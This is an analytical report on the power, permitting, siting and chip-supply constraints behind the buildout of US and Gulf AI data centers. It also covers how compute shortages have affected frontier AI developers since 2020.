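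Grid operators have to match supply and demand almost every second, so they study each large new customer before connecting it. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes how developers lengthen the queue for connection by filing speculative requests with several utilities at once. In mid-2024 the Ohio utility AEP had requests for 35 gigawatts, and the applicants for 68 percent of that capacity controlled no land. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand.

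New power plants would help, but they have to wait in connection queues too. SemiAnalysis expects no new gas plants on the US grid until 2028. Large turbines need blades that only a few Western companies can make, and some turbine makers have expanded cautiously because earlier booms ended in years of weak sales. Transformers and switchgear are also scarce, partly because data centers need them inside the building as well as at the power plant.

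Data center construction workers are also in short supply. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) puts the shortage at 288,000 workers in 2027. Electricians do about 30 percent of the work on site. Companies can cut on-site labor by about 63 percent by building more of the electrical and mechanical equipment in factories.

A company that generates its own power avoids the grid queue but needs an air permit. US regulators calculate how much a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. A typical gas plant needs a full federal review, with air-quality modeling and public comment, if that total exceeds 250 tons for any one pollutant. A plant of about 260 megawatts with good emission controls reaches that limit for nitrogen oxides. In Dallas and Houston, where the air fails federal ozone standards, the limit is 25 tons.

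### Ways to buy time

The table shows the estimated cost of on-site power at the prices Pandey and colleagues give for late 2025. The estimates assume 1.64 kilowatts of generators for each kilowatt of servers, the ratio at a large site in Shackelford County, Texas. The extra capacity covers cooling and breakdowns. They also assume that the generators last as long as the buildings, that gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, and that fuel use is typical for each technology. They exclude maintenance, which would add to the cost.

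| Source of power | Cost per kilowatt-hour | Time needed | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8.3 cents | Often several years | Queues, power lines, new plants |
| Gas turbines | 8.5–10 cents | 1–3 years if ordered in late 2025 | Factory output, air permits |
| Gas engines | 8.5–9.5 cents | 15–24 months | Maintenance of hundreds of units, electricians |
| Fuel cells | 11.5–14.5 cents | Weeks to install, once made | Factory output, little experience at large scale |

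Prices have risen since then. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a gigawatt of servers costs about $5 billion, which works out to roughly 13 cents per kilowatt-hour including fuel. At that rate, a data center would pay about $340 million a year more than it would for grid power, adding 4 percent to its total yearly costs.

In the example of the four-year grid connection, engines that arrive within 24 months would save the full 23 months of waiting. A turbine ordered from the factory in late 2026 would save no time, because the first free delivery slots are now after 2030. Buyers can instead take over someone else's order. In one such deal, the buyer paid 16 percent above the original price, or 46 percent with all costs included. This speeds up one project but doesn't increase the number of turbines the factory makes.

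Batteries usually store two to four hours of electricity, so they can't replace a power plant for long. They can smooth the sudden swings in power use during AI training and cover short outages.

Under flexible demand, a data center agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain, so a utility can connect it before building enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand. A gigawatt site that shut down for 1 percent of the year would lose about $85 million of computing, valued at cost, which is equivalent to 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. This approach doesn't work when the grid is short of power for many more hours than that, or when customers can't accept interruptions. Two Texas data centers that draw on existing power plants have to cut their use or switch to backup within 30 minutes of an order from the grid operator.

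Some developers take over sites that already have a grid connection. Bitcoin mines are attractive because they come with substations and transformers, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI Power Crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview. The supply of such sites is limited, and converting them takes time. The bitcoin miner Core Scientific planned to start delivering space to the cloud company CoreWeave by mid-2025, but permits, weather and a redesign delayed its site in Denton, Texas.

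On-site power is growing fast from a small base. Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market, count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for AI sites. But they expect only about 3 gigawatts of US data center capacity to run on such power by the end of 2026. Even if every order is real, most of the equipment is not yet producing electricity.

### xAI's site in Memphis

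xAI opened the 140-megawatt first phase of Colossus, its data center site in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. A project of that size typically took about two years. xAI avoided the wait for the grid by renting truck-mounted gas turbines and engines, which were available immediately. It would have had to wait for a factory to deliver new ones.

The chips' power demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which strained the turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries. The site later connected to the grid and could then keep its on-site generation as backup.

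xAI saved about 20 months compared with the typical two years. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10–12 billion a year in rent. At that rate, 20 months of computing at a 140-megawatt site would be worth $2.3–2.8 billion. Power was only part of the reason for the speed, so on-site generation doesn't account for the whole sum.

xAI put the data center for its second site, Colossus 2, in Memphis and the power plant a short distance away in Southaven, Mississippi. An affiliate bought a former Duke Energy property in Southaven in July 2025. Mississippi let xAI run turbines there as temporary equipment for up to 12 months without an air permit, and in March 2026 the state's permit board approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. Colossus 2 is now the largest known AI data center, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million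 H100s.

Other developers may find this route harder to follow. Opponents are challenging Mississippi's exemption in federal court. Residents of Memphis, who already face a high risk of cancer, feared the turbines would make the air worse, and the NAACP sued xAI, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

### What a month of delay costs

The loss from a delay depends on whether the owner already has the chips. If a transformer arrives late and a gigawatt of chips sits idle, the owner loses the rent but still pays for the equipment. If the owner learns of the delay early enough, it can order the chips later and lose only its profit for those months. Epoch AI estimates yearly costs of $8.5 billion, which would leave a yearly profit of $1.5–3.5 billion.

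| For 1 gigawatt of servers | Per month |
|---|---|
| Profit lost if the owner postpones buying chips | $125–290 million |
| Rent lost if the chips are already there | $830 million–1 billion |
| Revenue lost by a developer that earns $2 per dollar of compute | $1.7–2 billion |
| Extra cost if the price of grid electricity doubles | $49 million |
| Extra cost of on-site power | $29 million |

A month of idle chips costs as much as 17 to 20 months of doubled electricity prices, which is why developers care much more about when they get connected to power than about the rate they will pay for it. The earlier estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, that a company should accept double the US power price to open a year sooner, looks cautious by comparison.

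The third row uses Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute costs in the third quarter of 2026. Holbrook and colleagues give a much higher figure of up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt, or $8.3 billion a month. That may be possible for chips that only serve paying customers at current prices, but Anthropic also uses its compute for research and training.

On-site power is less risky if the plant stays useful after the grid connection arrives. If a developer used the plant for 23 months and then had to scrap it, the plant and its fuel would cost about $4.4 billion more than grid power over that time. The developer would gain $2.9–6.7 billion of profit from opening early, so it could lose money. In practice, it could keep the machines as backup or sell them, and the resale market is strong for now.

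### When a rich developer still has to wait

Oracle's Project Jupiter, a 1.3-gigawatt site in New Mexico for OpenAI, had funding and a customer. To avoid a full federal review, the developers split its power supply into two plants and asked for emission limits that kept each just below the threshold of 250 tons a year. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and they proposed to cap it at 248.9. State officials considered a cap so close to the threshold unenforceable. The developers lowered the cap, but the proposal drew about 7,155 public comments and the state ordered a hearing.

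In April 2026 they withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would cut emissions by about 92 percent. The fuel cells still needed gas, but the state land office had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and the pipeline missed its contractual start date of August 15. In August the state's supreme court also paused the air-permit proceeding.

The site was originally scheduled to be operating in late 2026. In June, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) forecast first power in 2029. By September, Holbrook and colleagues, from the same firm, expected gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. At $10–12 billion per gigawatt, each month of delay costs the site $1.1–1.3 billion in rent. Oracle could pay for cleaner equipment, but spending more could not speed up a court ruling or secure a route for the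 pipeline.

### State and local freezes

New York introduced the first statewide freeze on July 14, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop processing discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the state finishes reviewing the industry's effects. Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but there is no fixed deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The state must hold a technical conference on grid connections by the end of December and publish proposals by February 12, 2027.

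The freeze has large gaps. Developers can continue if the agency declared their application complete before July 14, or if they need only local permits. The order also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

In June, the legislature passed a stricter bill that would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. The bill was still on its way to the governor on December 2, according to Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

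Maine nearly became the first state to bar permits for data centers. Its legislature voted for a ban until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill in April 2026 because it did not exempt a project with strong local support. Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 megawatts of planned data center capacity in the state.

Local freezes have spread further. Brookings counted at least 100 localities that had approved one by late July, and at least 15 states that had considered a statewide pause. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most states now have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction. Most of these measures give officials time to write rules, but they can still add delay and cost because a developer may face different requirements in each county.

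### How much capacity the United States has lost

The research service Heatmap Pro counted 25 data center projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023. The 2025 projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). That is about 4 percent of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF expects US data centers to need by 2035.

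Larger totals mix cancellations with delays. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months. That total includes the full value of each delayed project, even one that opens only three months late. A gigawatt site costs roughly $15 billion without servers or on-site power, and about $45 billion with servers, so $130 billion represents roughly 3 to 9 gigawatts, depending on what the project values include.

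The data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to 11 gigawatts of data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, so much of that capacity had little chance of opening on time. Developers may still build it later, and their original dates may have been unrealistic.

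Knuhtsen and colleagues checked individual sites using permits and satellite images. Over six months, their forecast of the capacity that North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent, and their forecast for space rented from other companies changed by less than 5 percent. They had already left out most speculative projects, so their forecasts didn't change when those were canceled. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in defending its forecasts against rivals, but checking individual sites is more informative than adding up announcements.

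Late deliveries left Microsoft's spending about 10 percent below plan in the third quarter of 2026, though the company will probably spend the money later.

It is harder to measure how much construction moved to another state, because a company that loses a permit in one county may expand a site elsewhere without calling it a replacement. In the week of New York's freeze, Meta raised the planned capacity of its Louisiana site from 2 to 5 gigawatts, according to Tech Brew's *The data center alarm heard 'round the world*. There is no evidence that the freeze caused the expansion, but the 3 extra gigawatts are several times the capacity that New York's pipeline was likely to add.

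### Do the freezes slow AI?

Daniel Castro (2026), president of the technology think tank ITIF, opposed New York's order, warning that the United States would fall behind if it failed to build enough data centers. He also said that the infrastructure "will be built somewhere", which is a reason to expect construction to move. Before the order, building unions had similarly argued that a freeze would send data centers and jobs elsewhere, according to Newsday.

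New York is too small a market for its freeze to matter much nationally. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the state's pipeline at $10 billion, much of it in the early stages. At the costs above, $10 billion would build 0.2 to 0.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects US AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. If New York's projects were all for AI, would have opened by then and were not replaced, the national total would be 1 to 3.5 percent lower. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, that would delay growth by three days to two weeks.

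By May 2026, developers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts of grid connections in New York, about 1 percent of the more than 1,000 gigawatts requested nationwide. Bisnow reports that the state's commercial electricity rates, the second highest in North America, had already kept many developers away.

The same calculation gives a higher upper limit for the delay from local opposition as a whole. If all 4.7 gigawatts canceled in 2025 had been AI data centers due by late 2027, losing them would set compute back by two to three months. The true effect is probably much smaller, because many of the projects would have opened later or not at all, and the chips meant for them can go to any other site that has power. Cancellations reduce total compute only when powered sites are scarcer than chips.

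It is too early to measure the full effect of the 2026 freezes. A project starting construction in New York in July 2026 would have reached gigawatt scale around August 2028. Capacity figures for 2026 and 2027 mostly reflect permits and power agreements from earlier years, so they can't show whether the spread of local freezes will make suitable sites scarce later.

A national freeze would be much stricter, because developers could not avoid it by moving to another state. The bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would pause AI data centers above 20 megawatts that use certain high-performance equipment until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Brookings reports that the bill has gained little support. If such a law stopped new projects for a year but let existing ones continue, the gap in US capacity would appear about two years later. US data center expansion could fall up to a year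 behind its previous path, though developers could make up the difference if they had enough sites abroad.

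## Moving data centers to the Gulf and other cheaper places

A company facing higher costs in the United States can build data centers abroad instead. Moving keeps its compute growing only if the foreign site gets power and chips in time. The savings are also limited, because chips, the largest expense, cost about the same everywhere.

### Which work can move

Training and experiments can run almost anywhere. The chips in a training run have to be close to each other because they constantly exchange data, but they don't have to be near users. The finished model is a file, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a trillion-parameter model to another continent in about 13 minutes. Researchers can run experiments from their usual offices, so only the people who build and maintain the site need to live nearby.

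Most inference can move too. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal between New York and Abu Dhabi, about 11,000 kilometers apart, needs at least 0.11 seconds for the round trip. Someone who waits several seconds for an answer would hardly notice the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect distance to matter more as AI spreads to self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. Many countries also have privacy and data laws that keep some work within their borders, and armed forces have reason to avoid data centers that a foreign government could shut off.

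### Which costs fall

Servers and networking make up $6–7 billion of the $8.5 billion yearly bill in Epoch AI's model of a 1-gigawatt data center. If a foreign site halved every other cost, including electricity, buildings and maintenance, the bill would fall by 9 to 15 percent. Halving only the price of electricity would reduce it by 3.5 percent.

Cheaper capital could save more than cheaper power. A government fund that accepted a return of 6 percent instead of 9 would save the project about $590 million a year, twice as much as half-price electricity would.

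Moving data centers does little to reduce existing legal claims. Anthropic's settlement covered books it had already taken, and the states suing OpenAI are doing so over harm to their own residents. US copyright law generally doesn't cover copying done entirely abroad, so a developer that trained its models there might face fewer claims in future. But it would have to follow the other country's copyright law, which could be stricter.

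### Half-price power against a six-month delay

A company that built a 1-gigawatt data center in a country where electricity costs half as much as in the United States would save about $295 million a year on power. If the site opened six months later than a US one, the delay would cost $750 million to $1.7 billion in lost profit if the company could order its chips later, or $5–6 billion in lost rent if the chips had already arrived and sat idle. The savings would take two and a half to six years to make up the lost profit, or 17 to 20 years to make up the lost rent.

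Moving looks less worthwhile in the financial model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which covers the whole life of a 100-megawatt site. A 50 percent rise in the US electricity price reduces the site's value by $221 million, and a one-year delay reduces it by about $550 million. If halving the price adds as much value as the rise removes, it makes up for a delay of only about five months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that 100 megawatts of new chips earn nearly $200 million a month, about twice the rent used in the first calculation, and waiting for cheaper power makes less sense when compute earns more.

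The table uses the same model to show how much extra time a company could accept abroad to avoid a cost increase at home. It assumes the two sites are otherwise equal.

| Change in the United States | Loss per 100 megawatts | Delay abroad that costs as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million | 4 months |
| Electricity price rises 50% | $221 million | 5 months |
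| States end their tax incentives | $338 million | 7 months |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 10 months |
| Site opens a year late | $550 million | 12 months |

In many countries, data centers take too long to start operating for the move to be worthwhile. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 24 months to start operating in the US, compared with 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Even if US electricity prices doubled, moving to any of these three countries would not be worth the extra wait. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the fastest of the ten countries they studied, at 22 months, but that estimate does not include the effects of the 2026 war with Iran.

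### The UAE campus

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the UAE unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco.

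The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from September, puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. The first 200 megawatts were due to open by the end of the year, and G42 said work was going as planned.

The UAE builds quickly partly because its officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. But the full campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The UAE would therefore have to add a lot of generating capacity.

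Stargate UAE also depends on US permission to export chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 chips of this generation on just over 200 megawatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of Stargate UAE's planned capacity.

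The United States removed most of this obstacle on July 10, 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the UAE government and approved companies import advanced AI chips without a license. The approved companies include G42 and the related firm Core42, as well as OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Meta, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) and Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Other buyers in the UAE still need licenses.

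To keep their permission, G42 and Core42 must either become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again. G42 has held early talks with US companies about selling a majority stake, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). The American companies on the list have no such deadline, so OpenAI and its partners have more secure access to chips in Abu Dhabi than their Emirati host does.

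### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up Humain, a state-backed AI company, in May 2025, and the oil company Saudi Aramco now owns 49 percent of it. In September 2026 Humain planned 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. By November it had raised the 2030 target to 3 gigawatts, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

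Current capacity is far smaller. All the data centers in Saudi Arabia, including those that don't run AI, had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026. Humain's projects are mostly at an early stage:

- Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
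- The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to use up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a planned capacity of 360 megawatts, which will open in phases from late 2027.
- In October Humain invited bids to build a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh for about $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).
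- Humain has also appointed a contractor for early infrastructure work on a 6-gigawatt campus, as MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports.

The Riyadh contract works out to $10 million per megawatt, compared with about $15 million for a US site, excluding servers. The contract may leave out land, power equipment or other items that the US figure includes. If both figures covered the same items, building in Riyadh would save about $650 million a year per gigawatt, or 8 percent of the annual bill, which is more than free electricity would save.

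Financing is a bigger obstacle for Humain than for the American hyperscalers. At $45 billion per gigawatt including servers, 3 gigawatts would cost about $135 billion. In November Humain secured $667 million from a state infrastructure fund, and Arab News also reports shareholder contributions worth about $2.6 billion. Humain wants to raise another $2.5 billion from outside investors. Together these sums would pay for about 0.13 gigawatts, although Humain could borrow more and some customers may bring their own chips.

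The company is also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr, an adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on state money. So a project backed by a wealthy Gulf government won't necessarily get cheap capital.

Saudi Arabia does not have the UAE's new export status. Humain, like G42, got approval for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips in November 2025. According to SpaceDaily, Humain hoped to install 600,000 Nvidia units within three years, and the approval covers about 6 percent of that. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia capacity in October 2026, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed US customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*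 (2026) puts the 84 megawatts at about 27,000 chips, to be installed from late 2026 into 2027.

### How the war with Iran changed the risk

The Gulf states had presented themselves as stable places to invest, with cheap energy and few regulations. After the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) argues that the war ended the Gulf states' claim to stability.

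In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. Iran also claimed to have damaged an Oracle data center in the UAE in April, but the UAE denied it. The same month, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran had already attacked.

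The UAE is revising its plans. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that the first phase would continue with some added protection, while the remaining capacity would probably be spread across the country. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. Spreading the sites would make it harder for one attack to disable the whole project. But each site would need its own power connection, and a training run too large for one site would have to exchange data between sites.

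Insurance could cancel the savings from cheap power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance against war damage in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. At that rate, fully insuring a $45 billion site would cost $2.25 billion. Insurers were also limiting how much they would cover. Even a yearly premium of 1 percent of the construction and equipment cost would be $450 million, more than the $295 million that half-price electricity would save.

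Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that before the war, a data center in the UAE was worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. They then modeled two scenarios for the war's effects. In the milder one, construction takes six months longer, costs other than computing equipment rise 10 percent, and insurance costs 0.5 percent of the investment each year. This makes the UAE data center worth 1.7 percent less than the American one. In the more severe scenario, the delay is a year and the added construction and insurance costs are twice as large. The UAE data center is then worth 7.8 percent less, and the UAE ranks sixth of the ten countries in the model. The researchers stress that these estimates are highly uncertain because there is little good data on the war's effects.

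Developers have not abandoned the region. OpenAI reported good progress in the UAE in September, and Humain said the war had not delayed its plans. Companies have reason to finish projects already under way, so a better test will be whether they commit to new sites.

### Finland, Canada, India and Malaysia

Finland, Canada and India rank just behind the UAE and the United States in the model. All three would overtake the United States if US projects took a year longer, so each is less than 5.5 percent behind the United States.

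Finland and Canada offer cheap power and a cool climate. Cooling a 100-megawatt site in a hot country costs about $60 million more over the site's life than in Finland. Finnish authorities also process permits in parallel, which saves time, but the country is short of transmission lines. Much of Canada's power comes from hydroelectric dams, whose output provinces can't increase quickly. In 2025 Alberta's grid operator limited new connections for large users to 1,200 megawatts until it could expand the system.

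India is cheaper to build in but slower. It offers foreign data center operators that serve customers worldwide a 20-year tax holiday, which could save a 100-megawatt site more than $500 million, nearly as much as opening a year sooner would. A project that waits for the Indian grid takes about 39 months to start operating, compared with 30 for a similar US project. Land disputes can add years. The company Colt opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying land there. If India could build as quickly as the UAE, it would move ahead of Finland, Canada and the United States.

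For Malaysia, the main new limit is access to chips. On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), cites a high risk that buyers there will divert chips to other countries. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if certain reporting requirements are met. Microsoft could therefore still equip a data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian cloud company would generally need a license.

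The rule took effect the day it was published, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company that isn't exempt could therefore start construction under one set of export rules and finish under another.

Some companies hope to avoid land and grid limits by putting data centers in orbit. In November 2025 Google said it planned to launch two test satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. It estimated that the cost of launching such a system could compete with the cost of energy for a data center on the ground only if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which might happen by the mid-2030s.

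### Does a national restriction only move construction?

Castro's claim that data centers "will be built somewhere" is most convincing when a restriction covers only a small market. Some developers are reportedly choosing Belgium over Germany because Germany's grid is congested. A company that leaves one US state can also build in another without an export license or a change of suppliers.

Replacing construction in the whole United States would be much harder, because the country hosts about three-quarters of the world's most powerful AI computing capacity. Suppose a national freeze stopped all US additions for a year in which the country would otherwise have added three-quarters of the world's new compute. The rest of the world would have to build four times as much as planned to make up the difference. The table shows the effect if world compute would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold.

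| New capacity outside the United States | World compute after one year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1.4 times the starting level | 8 months |
| Twice the plan | 1.8 times | 5 months |
| Four times the plan | 2.6 times | none |

The calculation assumes that developers cannot put the extra chips in existing US data centers. It also leaves out the lag of about two years before a freeze reduces capacity. That lag would give companies time to build abroad, but only if they started as soon as lawmakers passed the freeze and could get power as quickly as they do at home.

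The Gulf could take only a small part of the US buildout by late 2027. If all of Stargate UAE were open by then, its 1 gigawatt would equal 3 to 5 percent of the 20 to 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects US AI data centers to need. Moving 25 gigawatts to the Gulf would require about 177 terawatt-hours a year, more than a fifth of what all the Gulf countries generated in 2023.

The US government could also stop the move by blocking exports of the chips. A construction freeze meant to protect local residents or electricity customers might leave exports alone, but lawmakers who wanted to slow AI itself would have reason to restrict both.

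Companies can escape a rise in US costs more easily than a freeze because they can move gradually, finishing their American projects and building some of the next ones abroad, starting at sites that already have power. If a foreign site costs 5 percent more than an American one, companies that build there would pay only about 5 percent more however much US costs rise, but only for as much capacity as that country can supply. For the first two years, most companies would have little choice but to pay the higher US cost or build less.

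## Compute shortages at frontier developers since 2020

A developer can run short of compute even while its supply grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI said in both 2023 and 2025 that it did not have enough chips. Shortages have clearly limited what developers could sell. It is harder to tell whether shortages slowed research, because developers announce limits on their products but seldom mention experiments they did not run.

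### The scale-up after 2020

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train. Two years earlier, OpenAI researchers had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold a year. That trend had ended by the time GPT-3 appeared. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten between 2015 and 2018. It estimated that GPT-3 cost $5–12 million and that a model on the old trend would have cost $0.2–1.5 billion. Money therefore probably limited training runs more than chip supply did in those years.

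*AI and Compute*, a January 2022 report by Lohn and Musser for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, forecast that the growth of training compute would soon slow, if it hadn't already. Lohn and Musser expected this because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors. They calculated that if the earlier trend continued, a single model at the end of 2025 would need every GPU (the main type of AI chip) in every data center for three years. They expected researchers to turn to better algorithms and to systems built for specific applications.

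The forecast correctly predicted that the old trend of tenfold annual growth would end. Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, an increase of 4.2 times a year. Tenfold annual growth would have produced an increase of more than 100,000 times. But training compute still kept growing several-fold a year, because after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors and cloud companies paid for far larger clusters than any built before. The forecast treated cost as an obstacle when training runs were still cheap compared with the profits of the large technology companies. How much those companies would pay depended on how much AI could earn, which was hard to know in early 2022.

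### From the 2023 chip shortage to GPT-4.5

ChatGPT's success made chips scarce within months. The main bottleneck was the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. In September 2023 the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all AI chips, said the company could meet about 80 percent of demand for packaging and would need a year and a half to catch up. OpenAI limited how many messages subscribers could send to GPT-4, and in November it stopped accepting new subscribers for about a month.

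SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that server makers used the tight supply of 2023 and 2024 to raise their profit margins, which sharply increased server prices. Yet Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, and OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2024. The shortage determined who got chips first and at what price, but the total supply still grew very fast.

In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "out of GPUs". Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* collects this and similar remarks by executives. OpenAI had just finished GPT-4.5 but released it only to subscribers paying $200 a month. Those paying $20 got it about a week later, after OpenAI had added more chips. The shortage delayed customers' access to the model but not its development, since it was already trained.

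By late 2025, some companies had chips but nowhere to run them, so ordering more would not have helped. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that chips could sit in inventory because he had no finished buildings with power to plug them into.

### Chip rents in early 2026

Rents for AI chips rose from late 2025, after a decline that most observers had expected to continue as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips replaced its older H100s. A Blackwell chip rented for $4.08 an hour in April 2026 on one widely reported index, up 48 percent from $2.75 two months earlier, according to Tunguz. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, raised its prices by 20 percent and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three.

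The size of the increase depends on the dates and the type of contract. Tunguz reported that the short-term rent for a B200, a Blackwell model, more than doubled on the Ornn Compute Price Index between early March and late April, from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour. Most rentals run for six months or longer, and SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose just under 40 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Frontier developers often sign for four or five years, so their average rent probably rose by less than the headlines suggested.

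Buyers with enough money could not always get chips. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for a cluster of 64 older Nvidia chips, half had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had paid two or three years earlier, although chips normally lose value as better ones appear.

SemiAnalysis also describes a case where higher costs reduced supply. When memory became more expensive in January 2026, server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of the memory. Some cloud operators then expected too little profit from new clusters and delayed or abandoned them, which made rents rise further. SemiAnalysis does not estimate how much capacity the operators gave up, but its account is more direct evidence that a cost increase cut purchases than anything Microsoft or Meta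 reported.

### Usage limits and dropped products

In late March 2026 heavy users of Anthropic's Claude complained of reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic had begun to count use at peak hours more heavily against subscribers' limits. It also stopped some outside tools from running on flat-rate subscriptions. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes serious capacity problems when both Europeans and Americans are at work. Anthropic limited its newest model to roughly 40 organizations, which Tunguz attributes to both capacity and security.

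OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products that would run on a new model, The Wall Street Journal reported in an article reposted by Low (2026). Businesses and developers had increased their use of OpenAI's models from 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" on "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute." She did not say whether those were research projects or products.

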